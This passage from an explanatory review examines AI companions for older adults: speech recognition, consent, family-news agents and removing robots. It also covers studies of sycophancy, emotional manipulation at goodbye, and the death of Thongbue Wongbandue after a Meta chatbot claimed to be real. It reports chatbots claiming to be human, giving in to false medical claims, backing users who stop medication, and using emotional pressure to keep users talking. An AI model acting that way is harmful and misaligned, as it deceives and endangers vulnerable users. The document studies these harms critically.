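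### Seeming genuine and seeming human

A study at the Singapore University of Technology and Design suggests that making a companion chatbot more like a person could put some older people off. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a chatbot that speaks and listens and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. They then answered questions about it and about whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life.

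Standard predictors of technology adoption among older people, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in their intentions to use the chatbot. Three ratings of its social qualities explained a further 27%: how genuine and responsive it seemed, how close people felt to it, as if talking with a friend, and how human it seemed. People who found it genuine or felt close to it were more willing to use it, but those who found it more human were less willing once the researchers adjusted for closeness.

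Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out that important qualification. Suppose Mrs Hall and her neighbour feel equally close to Ami Chat, but Mrs Hall finds it more human. The result suggests that she will be less willing to use it. But a more human chatbot may also make people feel closer to it, which would make them more willing. Everyone in the study used the same version, so it does not show which effect would be larger if designers made Ami Chat more human. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different versions.

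Participants also gave their opinions after a single session, and people who intend to use a chatbot may not do so. Some people do keep using this one, now called Ami-Go. *Can an AI chatbot help older adults feel less lonely?* (Mikhail, 2025) describes Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker who talks to it at least once a week, usually for ideas about how to enjoy life, and says it motivates her.

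People who rated their health worse were more willing to use Ami Chat, mainly those who had difficulty concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Some of the people most willing to use it may therefore be among those who need the most help.

### Telephones, screens, buttons and help with set-up

An ordinary telephone suits people who have no smartphone or cannot manage an app. NUS's *Can AI help improve care for older adults?* (2025) describes CareCall's weekly check-ins in South Korea as a response to a shortage of nurses. Most people in the Jeongeup study answered at least one call, but the study did not offer anyone an app, so it cannot show how many more people the telephone reached than an app would have. Ordinary telephone lines also cut out high frequencies that help people distinguish consonants, which is a drawback for anyone who is hard of hearing.

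A screen that shows the companion's words as text could help people who hear poorly. The closest test used a robot cat with icons on its collar. Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, randomly assigned 315 people over 65 to see animations of the cat with icons, sounds or both, and asked them what it was trying to communicate. The table gives the share who understood the cat.

| | Icons only | Sounds only | Both |
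|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine reminder | 85% | 41% | 62% |
| Invitation to play | 80% | 52% | 71% |
| Response to petting | 79% | 88% | 83% |
| Median of nine situations | 70% | 41% | 62% |

The icons helped most with practical messages, while purring conveyed pleasure well without an icon. Adding a meow to the pill icon made the reminder harder to understand, perhaps because people tried to interpret the sound as well. Captions that repeat spoken words should not cause that confusion, but the experiment did not test them. The experiment also took place online, whereas a person at home might not be looking at the robot when the pill icon appears, so a sound could still help attract attention.

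Large buttons help people with poor sight or unsteady hands. Ami Chat has large buttons, simple gestures and voice control. All 140 participants used the same design, so the study cannot show whether the buttons made a difference.

Help with set-up can prevent early failures. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues set up LOVOT and its charger in each woman's home and gave her illustrated, large-print instructions in English or Chinese. They also left telephone numbers for help, which nobody needed during the week. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without a set-up visit and excluded people with cognitive impairment. The RoBoHoN users, who had impairments or psychosis, rated the robot easy to use overall but gave lower ratings on needing technical support and on their own confidence.

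The first few exchanges may matter especially. Larubbio and colleagues cite research suggesting that older people prefer to learn without making errors, whereas users have to learn voice assistants by trial and error. When a request fails, the user has to start again without knowing what went wrong. Some older users became so careful to avoid mistakes that they had trouble learning the system. A helper who plugs in the device could therefore stay until Mrs Hall has asked for the weather and got the right answer several times.

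### Longer pauses and faster replies

Talking companions often treat a fixed length of silence as a sign that the user has finished speaking. If someone pauses to remember a neighbour's name, the software may reply before they finish the sentence. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, point out that this can cut off people with dementia who speak slowly. They recommend allowing longer turns, but did not test the idea.

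Longer pauses could worsen the delays that participants disliked in London and Osaka. Suppose a robot waits for one second of silence and then takes four seconds to prepare a reply. If its designers increase the wait to three seconds, Mrs Hall will have more time to remember the name, but every reply will take seven seconds instead of five. The designers could reduce the delay by having the robot start processing her speech while she is still talking, as Sota did in its second round.

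In *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) tested whether older people like a delay in a chatbot's replies. In Taiwan, 83 people aged 56 to 81 and 77 students used a text chatbot for five days. They were randomly assigned to receive replies either almost at once or after 10 to 60 seconds. Wang and Lo conclude that older adults preferred the delayed replies.

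Their figures offer little support for this. On a seven-point scale, older participants' satisfaction averaged 4.20 with the delay and 3.89 without it. The standard error of that difference is:

√(1.51² ÷ 36 + 1.16² ÷ 47) ≈ 0.30 points

The difference of 0.31 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Older participants were also slightly less willing to keep using the delayed version. The clearest result was that the students disliked waiting. People are used to waiting a minute for a text message, but they would probably think a robot had broken if it stayed silent that long.

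### Speech recognition for older voices and dialects

Older people tend to speak more slowly, pause more and sound hoarser, and speech recognition software has been trained on relatively few such voices. Researchers usually measure its mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. If Mrs Hall says "I forgot my blood pressure medicine this morning" and the software gets one of the eight words wrong, the rate is 12.5%.

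Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, measured the errors of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and then tuned it to older voices by training it on both real and artificial recordings. To make the artificial ones, they had a language model rewrite existing sentences as something an older person might say, and a speech program read them aloud in older voices. *SeniorTalk* (2025) tested Whisper on conversations between very old Chinese speakers, counting errors in written characters instead of words.

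| Speakers | Errors before tuning | Errors after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English, 70 and over | 4.1% of words | 2.1% |
| Korean, 75 and over | 11.6% of words | 4.8% |
| Chinese, very old | 57.7% of characters | 23.8% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of age. The English speakers were mostly reading sentences aloud, which is easier to recognise than conversation, and Lee and colleagues did not run the same tests on younger voices. The errors still matter. Before tuning, Whisper transcribed "grandchild" as "and child" and got the Korean for "blood pressure medicine" wrong. A language model could probably work out "grandchild" from the rest of the conversation, but guessing the name of a medicine would be more dangerous.

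Tuning is not always the best solution. On the Chinese recordings, another model, Paraformer, made errors in only 14.9% of characters without any tuning. Results for Dutch conflict. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) cut errors for older native speakers by 65%. But in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a general model did better than models tuned to older Dutch voices when ten older people in Leiden talked to a health chatbot. A tuned model may work best on speech that resembles its training recordings, so a care service should test the software with its own clients before choosing.

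Dialect causes similar difficulties at any age. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found that Whisper did worse on speech from north-east and south-east Scotland than on a standard set of recordings. Tuning the model to a dialect helped, but sometimes made it worse at using context. An 85-year-old from Aberdeen may be misheard because of both her age and her dialect, and separate tests of each cannot show how many of her words the software would miss.

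Speech recognition is a greater obstacle for people with dementia. Cohn and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Alexa. After adjustment for age and other factors, it made about 14 more errors per 100 words for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition. Its error rate for people with mild cognitive impairment did not differ from that for the cognitively normal group. The gap for dementia was smaller with the larger of the two versions tested, so even larger models may narrow it further. But free conversation is harder to transcribe than a short command. Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) tuned Whisper to the pauses, repetitions and broken sentences of people with dementia in *WhisperD*, and their best version still made about one error for every four words.

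### Reminders that it is a machine, and consent that changes

Repeated reminders that a companion is a machine, such as ElliQ's jokes, could help users who forget. The Ami Chat results suggest that older people may not mind a companion that is obviously artificial. But the study did not test reminders, and a person with dementia may react differently. If she forgets each reminder, the next one could upset her as if she were hearing it for the first time. Researchers could compare a spoken reminder with a constant visual cue, such as a plainly mechanical body, and record what users believe and how they feel.

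Asking for consent again at intervals would help when a user has forgotten what she agreed to, but the right amount of information to share may also change over time. Larubbio and colleagues describe research in which older people looked at storyboards of an AI assistant passing information to carers. The participants wanted to keep control for as long as possible and have the assistant share more only if their health declined. Mrs Hall might agree now to let Ruth see whether she has used the robot, and to let Ruth also see missed meals if a doctor later finds that Mrs Hall's memory has worsened. Ruth would still have to ask again when that happens, because Mrs Hall may have changed her mind.

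A companion could help to identify when someone should ask for help. In *Turkish-language Large Language Model-supported Voice Companion for Cognitive Monitoring*, Kilavuz, Akşan and colleagues (2026) gave ten people living alone a voice assistant whose daily session included a short memory and orientation test. All ten completed 30 sessions, averaging nearly 19 minutes each. Loneliness fell, though there was no comparison group. Everyone's test results stayed in the normal range, so the pilot does not show whether the system would detect a decline, or what should happen if it did. Daily testing also needs separate consent, since a person who wants company may not want the companion to assess their memory.

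### Agents that carry family news

Some designers try to use the companion to connect older people with their relatives. Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, tested a chatbot with 52 pairs of Japanese grandparents and grandchildren who lived apart. The average age was 77 for the grandparents and 22 for the grandchildren. For ten days, the chatbot messaged each person separately about five times a day to ask about their sleep, meals, whereabouts and plans.

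In half of the pairs, the chatbot also passed on news. For example, when one grandmother wrote that she was at home cleaning the shoe rack, it replied that her grandchild had also spent time at home the other day. Grandparents in this group received about 12 such items each. In the other half, the chatbot held the same kind of conversation but did not pass on news. This is a good comparison because that was the only difference between the groups.

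In answer to an open question about how the relationship had changed, 14 of the 26 grandparents who received news described an improvement, compared with 4 of the 26 who received none. Among the grandchildren, the figures were 16 and 6. One grandparent wrote that the news "made me want to see them". Grandparents who received news also left fewer of the chatbot's questions unanswered for hours.

A standard scale of closeness showed no difference between the groups. The open answers may reflect a change too small for the scale to detect, or people who knew that the chatbot was sharing news may have assumed that it was meant to bring them closer. The researchers also excluded the ratings of 23 of the 52 grandparents, who had failed a check on whether they were reading the questions carefully, and this made a difference harder to detect. Anxiety fell similarly in both groups, so the news did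 not cause the drop. The conversations might have, but the study cannot show this because it had no group without a chatbot.

Mitsuno and colleagues did not count calls or visits, so the experiment does not show that the chatbot led to more contact. A grandmother who learns that her grandson had pasta in Tokyo may ring to ask about the trip, or she may feel she has already heard his news. The chatbot could encourage her to ring by passing on only part of a story or suggesting that she ask him about it. Sharing this news also reduces privacy. Participants had agreed that the chatbot might share parts of their conversations, but a 22-year-old may still be surprised by what it tells his grandmother.

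### Taking a companion away

A user can feel a loss even when her robot is replaced by an identical one. During the RoBoHoN study, the researchers replaced the customised robots with the standard model. The new robot counted the days since its first activation, and when the 85-year-old with psychosis saw that the count had restarted, she was confused and felt something had been broken off. The other women noticed no difference. Nagata and colleagues recommend carrying over such counters and personal settings, and telling users plainly about any replacement.

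Removing a robot permanently could be harder for users. In their earlier review, Gasteiger and colleagues described users who reported more loneliness after Paro was removed. At the end of the RoBoHoN study, four of the five women wanted to keep using the robot. Nagata and colleagues call for exit plans that reduce distress, but they do not set out or test one. A plan might include telling the user the end date before she starts, shortening the sessions over several weeks, and arranging a regular call from a person before the last session. Someone with memory problems may forget the date, so she would need reminders, and a relative or care worker should be there when the robot is taken away.

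Such a plan needs someone to manage the ending. Researchers can visit five women, but if a company closes its service, thousands of robots could stop working on the same day. A council could reduce that risk with a contract that requires the company to give notice and provide a copy of each user's stored notes for a replacement system.

The user may also die while they still have the robot. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should then happen to the robot and the personal information it holds. Relatives might value a record of Mrs Hall's last conversations, but she may have told the robot things she would not have told them. She could decide in advance who may have the record, and the set-up visit would be a sensible time to ask her.

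## Tests of false information and manipulation

In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% of the chat sessions participants shared included requests for emotional or social support, including talk about health concerns. A companion can harm users by replying wrongly to such requests or by playing on their feelings to keep them talking. Researchers have tested for both problems, but mostly with simulated users or middle-aged adults, so the results may not fully apply to older people.

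### How a companion can mislead

A language model can produce text that is plausible but false. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so users can't rely on its tone to warn them of an error.

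A companion may also agree with a user's false beliefs, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Training is one cause, because developers adjust models towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

Some companions claim to be human. When Futurism asked a popular "therapist" character on Character.AI whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "a real-life trained therapist", contradicting the service's disclaimers. Thongbue Wongbandue, an older American, had a fatal fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had made a similar claim.

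A company could also use a companion to sell things. Users don't see the standing instructions that the software adds to each conversation, and the company could include a line there to promote one brand of joint supplement. If Mrs Hall mentioned her sore knee, the companion would recommend that brand. It would sound like a friend's advice, and she would have no way of knowing that someone had paid for it.

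A long relationship may make any of these more persuasive. Mrs Hall would probably be wary of a leaflet from an unfamiliar company, but she may be less wary of a robot that has asked about her knee every morning for a year and has usually given her accurate weather forecasts.

### A question about stopping a medicine

Suppose Mrs Hall takes a tablet for high blood pressure and for the past week has felt dizzy when she stands up. She tells her robot that she is going to stop taking the tablets because they are making her ill. The tablets may be causing the dizziness, as blood pressure medicines can, but it may have another cause, and suddenly stopping some of these medicines can be dangerous.

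A companion that agrees too readily sympathises, tells Mrs Hall that she knows her own body best and says that stopping the tablets sounds sensible. It then saves a note that they made her dizzy and she has given them up. The next morning, it uses that note in its greeting and asks whether she feels better without them. When Ruth objects on Saturday, Mrs Hall answers that the robot thought it was a good idea.

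*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with long-term memory, calls this kind of failure "memory-induced sycophancy". It occurs when a stored belief or trait of the user influences an answer that should be neutral and factual. In Mrs Hall's case, the belief started as a guess, and the note made it look like an established fact.

A companion that checks can be just as sympathetic. It asks which tablets she takes and when the dizziness comes on. It says the tablets could be the cause, but that she should speak to her pharmacist or doctor before stopping them. It records in its notes that she has been dizzy and plans to ring the pharmacist, so the next morning it asks whether she has. If she insists she has made up her mind, it acknowledges that the decision is hers and repeats the advice.

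Real chatbots have behaved like the first companion. For *No license required*, a report from two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. The chatbots at first discouraged harmful behaviour such as stopping medication abruptly. As the conversations went on, two supported the test user in tapering off antidepressants and supplied personalised plans. One encouraged the user to follow its plan instead of the doctor's advice. In the AI Incident Database, a tester describes a two-hour conversation in which a character gradually took up the tester's negative feelings about the psychiatrist and the medicine.

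Five conversations cannot show how often this happens, and the testers were looking for weaknesses. The change over time is still worrying for companions, because a user may talk to one for far longer than two hours. A safety check based on one question and one answer would have passed both characters that later wrote tapering plans.

### How often chatbots give up a correct answer

Chatbots do well on many plain health questions. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026. Gemini did best, with 98% correct, and ChatGPT did worst, with 86%. However, such questions do not include the user's own opinion, and several studies show that models do worse when a user disagrees with them.

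*SycEval*, an early test of this by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, used ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical advice. According to *SycoEval-EM* (2026), the models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. The higher figure from the same test, 58%, also includes cases in which a challenge moved the model from a wrong answer to a right one. *SycoEval-EM* itself ran 1,875 simulated emergency consultations with 20 models, whose rates of giving in to patients' demands ranged from 0% to 100%.

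*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (Hazare, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) on questions about treatment, which are closest to Mrs Hall's. The researchers wrote 200 cases, which the models answered correctly, and then had simulated users challenge the answers. The models gave in 7.1% of the time, ranging from 2.4% for the best model to 15.3% for the worst.

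The timing of a false claim can also matter. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five models whose weights anyone can download. The models endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when it was part of the user's first question, but gave in 7.0% of the time when the user made the same claim after a correct answer. The second rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Mrs Hall is therefore more likely to be misled if she argues with a correct answer than if she states her theory at the start, although *SycEval* found the opposite.

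The two studies also differ on which users are most at risk. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in more often to people who claimed to be doctors or medical students than to members of the public. Hazare and colleagues found that models gave in more often to users in vulnerable roles than to those with authority. It is therefore unclear whether a model would give in more or less often to an anxious 79-year-old than to someone who says she is a doctor.

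*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) was the hardest of these tests and found the highest rates of models accepting false information. It gave nine models 1,391 medical cases written as a patient's own account. Another model played the patient and insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three more turns, without adding any new symptoms. On average, the nine models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when it was close to the correct one.

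The table shows results for four of the models. The second column counts any change of diagnosis, including a change to one the patient had not suggested.

| Model | Changed its diagnosis when the patient proposed a close but wrong one | Adopted a disease the researchers had invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B (trained on medical data) | 48.3% | 26.2% |
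| Gemma-3-27B (same base model, no medical training) | 79.2% | 50.0% |

The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations even when the simulated patient only expressed mild doubt and suggested no other diagnosis. They adopted a false diagnosis most often, in 43% of conversations, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Manoranjan and colleagues compare this with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. He refused treatment after an AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication, and he died of his cancer.

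These rates are higher than those of Hazare and colleagues partly because diagnosis from a description is uncertain, whereas the models already agreed on the treatment in Hazare's cases. Manoranjan's patients also kept up the pressure for longer. Real patients would use less medical language and might give up sooner.

### Have newer models improved?

The best evidence of improvement comes from comparing models on the same test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the free versions of the two most widely used assistants when Manoranjan and colleagues ran their test. They adopted close but wrong diagnoses in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, compared with the average of 32%, and almost never accepted an invented disease. But pressure from the patient still lowered each model's accuracy on exam-style cases by about 12 percentage points, a drop similar to that of the best of the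 open models.

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models also tend to be better at resisting pressure from users. It warns that models trained to reason at length before answering can use that reasoning to justify a user's mistake, especially when the user claims authority.

Companies' models rank differently from test to test, so a care service cannot rely on a model's brand. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found that Gemini models resisted pressure best, followed by OpenAI's models and then Claude. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, however, Claude did better than OpenAI's model.

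Improvements in the newest models also do not automatically reach Mrs Hall, because the company that makes her robot chooses the model and may keep an older or cheaper one for years. Buyers could ask which model a companion uses, and ask for the tests to be repeated whenever the company changes it.

### The cost of warmth

Companies usually want a companion to sound warm, but warmth can make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warm versions' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

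Training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style did not cause a similar loss, so the warmth was probably responsible. Instructing a model to be warm, which is easier for a company than retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The result about sadness matters most for companions, because lonely and bereaved people are more likely to sound sad. If Mrs Hall says that she misses her husband and then asks about her tablets, a warm model may answer less accurately than if she had asked only about the tablets. The British trial of warm and cool chatbots suggests that the extra warmth may also do little for her loneliness.

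The role a company gives its companion may also affect how readily it challenges the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested how having personal information about a user changes a model's behavior. With that information, the model challenged the user's assumptions more when it acted as an adviser, but as a social peer it abandoned its position more often when the user disagreed. A companion normally acts as a peer, but its designers could have it switch to an adviser's instructions whenever a conversation turns to medicine or money.

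Users may not welcome a less agreeable companion. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked an agreeable AI over a more balanced one. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. Over several weeks, people who used the agreeable AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This supports one account of how companions could replace human contact, in which an undemanding companion makes friends seem like more effort.

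### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Companion apps that earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six such apps do when a user tries to leave. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

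Five of the apps replied to 374 of 1,000 farewells with emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. It used no emotional pressure in 200 farewells, which shows that companies can avoid it.

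De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each received one of six randomly assigned replies and could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
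| Pretended physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 43% of users replied politely and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Someone who would never hang up on a caller may find it equally hard to leave an AI companion mid-conversation.

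The hint was the most effective tactic and also provoked the least resistance. In another experiment, people who read it thought it was more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. Regulators who wait for complaints may therefore miss this tactic.

An extra minute and a half is a small loss, and nobody in the experiment had used the chatbot for long. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five-minute and 15-minute conversations, but this is weak evidence about a companion someone has had for a year. Participants' average age in these experiments ranged from 42 to 46. The audit did not include ElliQ, CareCall or any other companion intended mainly for older people. When a public agency pays a fixed price for a robot, its maker has less reason to prolong each conversation, although makers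 also cite high use as evidence of success.

De Freitas and colleagues tested pressure to keep talking but did not test pressure to buy. Three of the apps carried advertisements, and all except Flourish sold premium extras, so keeping a user in conversation longer also gives the company more time to sell to them.

### Are older people more at risk?

Age affects the sharing of false news, belief in it and vulnerability to fraud in different ways. Research on the 2016 American presidential election found that Facebook users over 65 shared far more links to fake news sites than younger users did, although most people of every age shared none. This research contributed much to the common view that older people are especially easy to mislead. Sharing also depends on habits and familiarity with social media, so a person may pass on a story without having read it closely.

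In more recent experiments that asked people to judge whether headlines were true, older adults generally did at least as well as younger ones. Long experience of news and politics may help them, but it would help less with a claim about a new medicine or a remark from a trusted companion that does not look like news.

Fraud is different because the message asks the person to do something. Reuters (2025) and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older American volunteers. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away private information. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

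That is about 12 people, so the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The reporters had also picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to succeed. For comparison, Reuters cites a 5.8% success rate for test emails that clients of Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, sent to their own employees. But that figure is a share of emails, not people, and many employees have had training. The test shows that chatbot-written fraud can work on older people, but no younger group received the same emails, so it is unclear whether such fraud works better on older people than on others.

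Other evidence suggests that some older people are at greater risk. An earlier experiment sent simulated phishing emails to younger and older people every day for three weeks, and older women were the most likely to click. Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures cited by Reuters. Such totals depend on how much money people have and whether they report the crime, as well as on how easily they are deceived.

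Criminals can run companion chatbots themselves. Think Global Health describes older adults who look for company on social media or a dating app and unknowingly start talking with a chatbot that poses as a real person. The fraudster behind it wants to obtain personal information or spread malicious software. The chatbot can hold friendly conversations with many lonely people at once, and each may come to trust it before it asks for anything.

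None of the tests described here measured how often a companion gives older users false information, or how often those users believe it. The accuracy tests used simulated users, the Reuters test used emails, and the trials of companions with older people measured outcomes such as loneliness and mood. The risk may be higher for some users. De Freitas suggests that bereaved people may be more open to a companion's appeals for care, and someone with memory problems may find it harder to notice when an answer contradicts what their doctor said. But a woman who has taken the same tablets for 20 years may know enough about them to notice when a companion's answer is wrong.

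Isolation could make mistakes harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer friends and relatives disclosed more to their chatbots, as did older users, though only slightly. If Mrs Hall tells only the robot that she plans to stop her tablets, she misses the chance that someone at the lunch club would tell her to ring the surgery.

### Correcting false claims and warning of scams

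For someone who has nobody else to ask, a well-built companion could fill the role of that person at the lunch club. It is available when a worrying message arrives, and the user can ask it as often as they like whether a letter from the bank is real. The editorial on health advice reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for questions about health and wellness, so evidently many people want such a service.

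Some evidence suggests that chatbots can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 American experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which researchers had instructed to argue against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A companion instructed to be pleasant might not have challenged the belief.

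Giving the model reliable information makes it give in to false claims less often, but sometimes only slightly. Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions in half of their trials. This reduced how often the model gave in from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim was in the first question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the user made the claim after a correct answer. A companion with Mrs Hall's medicine leaflet in its instructions could therefore still abandon the right answer when she objects.

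The same weakness could affect warnings about fraud. Suppose Mrs Hall receives a message from someone who claims to be her grandson and to need £800 by tonight. If she asks the robot whether the message might be a scam, it will probably advise her to ring her grandson on his usual number. If she says she is sure it is him and asks how to make the transfer, she needs a warning even more, but a companion that agrees too readily may simply explain the steps.

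Researchers could test this by showing older companion users a mix of genuine and fraudulent messages, with half the users randomly assigned to consult the companion before judging them. They would need to count the genuine messages that people rejected as well as the scams they accepted. A companion that treated every message as fraud would protect Mrs Hall's savings, but it might persuade her to ignore a real message from her grandson.

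## Individual cases of rescue and harm

Tests with simulated users can measure how often a model gives a wrong answer, but not what happens to a real person who believes it. Reports of individual cases record what the companion said, what the user did next and when another person found out. A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm or rescue is possible and show the steps that led to it. The evidence for the cases below ranges from chat transcripts to a remark by the chief executive of the company that sells the product.

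### Thongbue Wongbandue

The best-documented death of an older user is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, which Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025). Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef who lived with his wife, Linda, in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often wrote to friends in Thailand late at night.

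He came across "Big sis Billie" on Facebook's messaging service. Meta, which owns Facebook, had designed the chatbot to act as a supportive older sister. His first message was the single letter T, apparently a typing error. His family gave Reuters the transcript of the entire conversation, which was only about a thousand words long.

Wongbandue first addressed the chatbot, Billie, as a sister and suggested that it visit him. The chatbot asked whether he was hinting at something more than a "sisterly sleepover". He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked Billie. He never asked for romance. When he wrote that he would not die before they met, the chatbot claimed to have feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He proposed that they meet before going any further, and it offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He offered to visit instead, and repeatedly asked whether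 Billie was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, close to a blue tick, Meta's mark for an authentic profile. The chatbot's answer was probably more convincing than the label to a confused man who had asked a direct question.

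On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. Linda knew he no longer had friends in New York and feared someone meant to rob him. She put their daughter Julie on the phone to dissuade him, asked him to help with an errand, had him chat with the neighbours and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 pm he jogged off towards the station. About half an hour later he fell near a university car park and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

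Several people tried to help Wongbandue that day, but none of them knew that his friend was a chatbot. His family didn't open his Facebook messages until the day after the fall. He had told the chatbot about his stroke and his confusion, but nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that anyone at Meta saw the conversation.

Julie thinks he probably believed that a woman was waiting for him only because the chatbot claimed to be real. The transcript supports her view, because he asked for reassurance before he asked for the address. He might have had a serious fall anyway, since he was already unwell and getting lost, but he was hurrying for a train in the dark because the chatbot had invited him.

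### Meta's response and what followed

Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It did say that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version of the character had used. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company acknowledged was authentic. The rules did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing meetings. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults.

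Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters. They often suggested meeting in person without prompting, and Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan, so Wongbandue's conversation was not a one-off. An Instagram account for the same character has since gone offline, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users*.

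In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University points out that the victim in this case was an adult, and worries that policymakers will rely too much on age limits, which don't protect adults.

In December 2025, a group of American state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Meta and 12 other AI companies. They put Wongbandue's death first in a list of harms and quoted the "I'm REAL" message. Among other things, they asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to warnings that stay visible on the screen where people type, independent audits, and a procedure for recalling a chatbot if its maker cannot stop dangerous outputs. A permanent warning would not scroll away as the notice did, but neither did the "AI" label under Billie's name, and Wongbandue still set out. He might have been better protected if the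 chatbot had answered truthfully when he asked whether it was real.

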